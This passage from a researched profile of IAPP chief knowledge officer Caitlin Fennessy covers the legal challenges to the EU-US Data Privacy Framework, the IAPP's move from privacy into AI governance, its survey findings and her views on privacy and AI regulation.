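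The declaration is much weaker than the accord she wanted. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, points out that it is not legally binding. Its signatories said the principles came from their "existing laws and practices", so no country had to change anything. They agreed to count another country's effective use of the principles in favor of data transfers there, but that could not settle the dispute over transfers to the US, because the EU's court had already found existing US law inadequate.

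### The Data Privacy Framework and its challengers

The EU and the United States negotiated another adequacy decision. In October 2022, President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which set new limits on signals intelligence. A regulation from the attorney general created the Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. On that basis, the Commission adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023. The order and the regulation addressed the two faults the EU Court of Justice had found in the Privacy Shield, but Congress did not change the surveillance laws.

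Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. According to a summary by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, he argued that the new review court was not independent of the US government and that American agencies still collected data in bulk without clear enough limits or prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. The ruling was a setback for noyb's prediction, but not a final one, because the General Court ranks below the Court of Justice. According to Engadget's *European court rules in favor of the latest US and EU data*, the judges assessed US protection only as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision.

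US law changed on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for the decision to be withdrawn. It also said that the review court's independence rests on an executive order that a president can change at any time. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reported that Schrems announced a new lawsuit in July. The European Data Protection Board also asked the Commission to review the framework.

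EU and US officials defended the Data Privacy Framework at an IAPP conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who succeeded Fennessy at the Commerce Department and now directs the new program, said the ruling had no practical effect on the FTC's duty to enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access, and that her colleagues were still assessing it with US officials. More than 3,700 organizations were taking part in the framework. As of 19 November 2026, Latombe's appeal was pending at the Court of Justice and Schrems had not yet filed his case, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

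## Chief knowledge officer since October 2021

On 4 October 2021, IAPP announced that Fennessy would succeed Omer Tene as chief knowledge officer. Tene, a former law professor, was leaving after eight years to become a partner at the law firm Goodwin, but he stayed on as a senior research fellow. Bryant, in *Caitlin Fennessy to lead as IAPP VP, chief knowledge officer*, quotes Tene as wanting "to step back into the fray" because so much new law and enforcement was coming in Europe, China, Brazil and the US states. Fennessy's new job was to help the association's 70,000 members keep up with these changes.

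IAPP's page of "thought leaders" still listed her as chief knowledge officer on 25 May 2026.

### What the job covers

The announcement gave Fennessy four areas to guide: research, publications, communications and programming. By March 2023 her biography also included external affairs.

The research consists of surveys, reports and reference tools. The recent *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026) examines how AI, diverging national rules and geopolitical tension are changing the risks companies face. When a podcast host pressed Fennessy to name a favorite, she picked a tracker of US state privacy laws and bills that lets readers compare their provisions side by side.

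The publications include a free daily newsletter and regular columns. In *A view from DC*, published on 4 December 2026, Zweifel-Keegan, who heads the IAPP's Washington office, describes how proposals for AI safety laws have shifted from regulating individual models to regulating the speed of development.

Programming means choosing conference sessions and speakers. Prince Harry gave a keynote at the 2026 Global Summit, held in Washington around the beginning of April. The summit also had a working session on whether financial institutions should build new processes for AI or extend existing ones. Ashley Casovan, who heads the IAPP's AI Governance Center, hosted that session and described the event in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* (2026).

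Communications covers press releases and requests from journalists, who can ask the IAPP for an expert to interview. The IAPP does not define external affairs, but the term usually means relations with governments, regulators and other organizations, and much of Fennessy's public work fits that description.

IAPP's *Staff*, a directory from December 2025, lists separate directors for research, programming and communications, as well as an editorial director. Fennessy presumably sets the direction and they manage the daily work, but the directory gives only names and titles, so it doesn't show whether all four report to her.

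The AI work can be credited most clearly to Casovan. A column from the association's Canadian office calls her "the person leading up the AI charge" (IAPP). In September 2026 she published *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which sets out the jobs involved in governing AI and the skills each requires.

Joe Jones, the research and insights director, works across all the association's subjects. With a colleague he produced *RegTech Report 2026*, about the software that companies use to comply with digital regulation. He came to the IAPP from the British government, where he was the official responsible for international data transfers. In June 2022, while he was still in that job, Fennessy interviewed him and two other officials for *The Global Cross Border Privacy Rules Forum* (2022), about a new body for the certification scheme she had worked on at APEC. One of the other officials was Shannon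 Coe, her former colleague at Commerce.

### From privacy to AI governance

When Fennessy took the job, the IAPP described itself as an information privacy community. It still did in December 2023, although by then it had published a syllabus for AI governance professionals, and IAPP (2023) reported that 60 percent of organizations had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within a year. By September 2024, IAPP (2024) called the organization the home of "privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility professionals". That year the IAPP studied what it called "digital entropy", the disorder that new technologies and rules create in companies' existing management structures.

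The IAPP created a center for cybersecurity law, which Jim Dempsey, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, directs. The association's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* was the first edition to include pay for AI governance work. More than 1,600 people from over 60 countries answered the salary survey in March and April 2025.

The conferences changed their names last. The Global Privacy Summit became the Global Summit in 2026, which the legal news service MLex (2026) linked to the association's move into AI. That October, Houlihan attended a Seattle conference whose title now ended in "+ AI Governance" (Houlihan, *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*). In November, Roccia's *A view from Brussels* (2026) referred to the former Europe Data Protection Congress as the Europe Congress.

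All of this happened while Fennessy oversaw the IAPP's research, publishing and events, so she very likely had a large part in it. But none of the announcements attributes the decision to her, and the association also has a president and a chief strategy officer.

### Why privacy staff got the work

Fennessy explained the IAPP's reasoning on the Red Clover Advisors podcast in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Companies had no AI governance teams, she said, so they turned to their privacy staff, who already knew many of the relevant principles.

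She cited the IAPP's first major AI report, which drew on interviews with people in charge of AI governance in several industries. More than half of the organizations developing new approaches to AI governance were building them on mature privacy programs. Where an organization had published guidelines for responsible AI, legal and privacy staff had played a major role in 80 percent of cases. About 40 percent of organizations were adapting their privacy impact assessments, the written checks a company makes before using personal data in a risky way, to cover algorithms as well.

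Some people doubted that AI governance was a privacy issue. Fennessy said the IAPP did not think this mattered, "because privacy professionals are being asked to do the work". That is a good reason for a professional association to train its members, but it does not show that they are the right people for the job. She acknowledged that the job requires more than they already know. Transparency means something different for an AI system, she said, and there is much more concern about bias and about where training data comes from.

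### What the IAPP found in 2025

IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) has broader evidence on who does this work. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered its spring 2024 survey, which included 25 questions on AI governance. Seven companies, including Mastercard and IBM, also described their own arrangements.

Of the organizations surveyed, 77 percent were working on AI governance, including close to 90 percent of those already using AI and 30 percent of those not using it. But only 39 percent had an AI governance committee, and 64 percent of respondents considered their budget insufficient. The most common obstacles, each cited by 49 percent, were that people in the organization did not understand the technology and that they did not understand what the rules required.

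The results support Fennessy's account of who gets the work. Asked which functions would take on more of it, 57 percent of respondents named privacy, slightly more than named legal and compliance, security or IT. At Mastercard, for example, the privacy and data strategy teams had worked together since they prepared for the GDPR, and in 2022 the company combined them into a central AI governance program. The team screens AI projects and sends any that might be high-risk to a council of senior leaders, which the chief privacy officer co-chairs.

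It is harder to tell whether privacy staff do the work better. Overall, 52 percent of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organization could comply with the EU's AI Act. The figure was 67 percent where the privacy function had primary responsibility, according to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report*, the study's summary page. These figures measure confidence rather than compliance, and the Act had not yet taken effect when people answered. Organizations that put privacy staff in charge may also differ from the rest in other ways. The study found no clear best practice for where to place the team.

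The 77 percent is probably too high for companies in general, since people who answer a privacy association's governance survey tend to work at places that take governance seriously. The IAPP also produced the study with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and the IAPP sells AI governance training, so both benefit if companies decide they need more AI governance.

Research falls within Fennessy's remit, but she has no named role in the study. Sentinella, Casovan and Jones are the IAPP contributors to its summary, *At a glance AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), and Jones wrote the foreword to the full report with Evi Fuelle of Credo AI.

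### Her views on regulation

On the 2023 podcast, Fennessy was more outspoken about privacy law than about AI. She said "it continues to shock me" that the United States was almost alone among major democracies in having no federal privacy law. The year before, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act had come closer to becoming law than any earlier bill of its kind. Still, she expected many more state laws before a federal one, and thought a separate bill on children's privacy would probably move first. She also thought that if a state let individuals sue companies for privacy violations, Congress would quickly try to override the state law with a national one.

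She also thought people paid too much attention to the size of fines. She considered it more important that a regulator make a company change how it did business, as she believed European regulators had begun to do with their January 2023 decisions on Meta. In the United States, she saw the FTC moving from deception cases, which concern broken promises, to unfairness cases, in which it can object to a practice even if the company disclosed it.

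Later in 2023, she applied similar thinking to AI in IAPP's *Regulators' rulebook for AI*, her fullest written statement on the subject. Most countries had no dedicated AI laws yet, but regulators were already investigating AI companies under existing laws. Fennessy collected the questions regulators were asking and advised companies to build their systems and governance programs so that they could answer those questions. She argued that rebuilding an algorithm after a regulator intervened would cost far more.

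If the Ohio manufacturer buys software that ranks job applicants, then going by Fennessy's list, it should be ready to explain how the software reaches its decisions and to show whether the software disadvantages applicants of a particular race or sex. Applicants with disabilities must get a fair assessment. The company should also know what its contract requires of the vendor, because regulators look at the companies that use AI systems as well as those that develop them.

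Many of the FTC's questions were about people and paperwork, such as who assessed a product's risks, what expertise they had, and when a company had decided against releasing a product after an assessment. Fennessy thought this emphasis made sense, because policies are meaningless without professionals to carry them out. That conclusion also suits the IAPP, an association of such professionals, and she ends by recommending its AI governance syllabus.

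Privacy law requires companies to use no more personal data than they need, but AI developers regarded ever larger data sets as the key to progress. Fennessy called this problem largely unresolved and suggested that filtering or anonymizing personal data before training might be part of the solution.

In the article, Fennessy explains what regulators wanted in 2023 without arguing for or against any of the AI laws then under discussion. It is the most recent written piece on the IAPP's list of her contributions, which continues into 2025 with talks and panels. No comparable statement by her on AI from 2025 or 2026 has turned up.

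Fennessy moderated a panel in Brussels on 20 November 2025 with executives from Allianz France, Microsoft and the online retailer Zalando. They discussed why companies were appointing senior leaders to oversee privacy, AI governance, online safety and cybersecurity compliance together. The session notice, IAPP's *Rebooting Digital Governance* (2025), presents these appointments as a way to manage risk more efficiently and give boards a clearer view. Fennessy may well agree, but the notice does not quote her.

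### How far the views are her own

The IAPP puts a note on its opinion columns, such as Casovan's of 2 December 2026, stating that it is "policy neutral" and publishes a broad range of views. The note describes the association's position. Employees can still have opinions, and Casovan and others publish theirs under their own names.

Fennessy oversees communications and external affairs, so readers could easily take her remarks about a bill for the IAPP's position. This may be why she tends to describe and predict rather than advocate. On the podcast, she called the lack of a federal privacy law shocking but never said that Congress should pass the bill then under discussion.

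Her remark about the missing federal law is good evidence of her views, because she was clearly describing her own reaction. When she explained why the IAPP had taken on AI, she said "we" and gave the association's reasoning, which she presumably shares. In her 2021 essay on surveillance, which she wrote before her promotion and published elsewhere, she argues for a policy much more openly than she does in her article on AI.

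The IAPP can have a stake in regulation while staying neutral about particular laws. Nine in ten respondents in its *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025) considered regulation helpful for using data and technology and achieving business results. The respondents work in digital governance, and their jobs exist in large part because of regulation.

### Public conversations and outside posts

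Much of Fennessy's public work is interviewing people, especially regulators. At the Global Privacy Summit in 2025, she spoke with Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, about Holyoak's priorities for the year. She had similar conversations with FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in 2022, with Ashkan Soltani, the head of California's privacy agency, in 2023, and with Anu Talus, who chaired the European Data Protection Board, in 2024.

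Her guest at the 2026 Global Summit was the novelist Salman Rushdie. According to Casovan, Rushdie said that a tool is not in itself a moral object, which Casovan took to mean that people are responsible for how they use technology. He also said that the attack that nearly killed him had changed how he thought about privacy. He thought the amount of privacy a person needs depends on the circumstances, and recalled from his childhood in India that poorer people often have little of it.

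Fennessy has also held three advisory posts outside the IAPP, according to a speaker biography from the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity event. She was a founding member of the UK's International Data Transfers Expert Council, which advises the British government on the kind of rules she once negotiated for the United States. She also served on a task force on trusted data sharing at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic relations, and on the advisory board of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit in Washington. The biography is undated, so she may have since left any of these posts.
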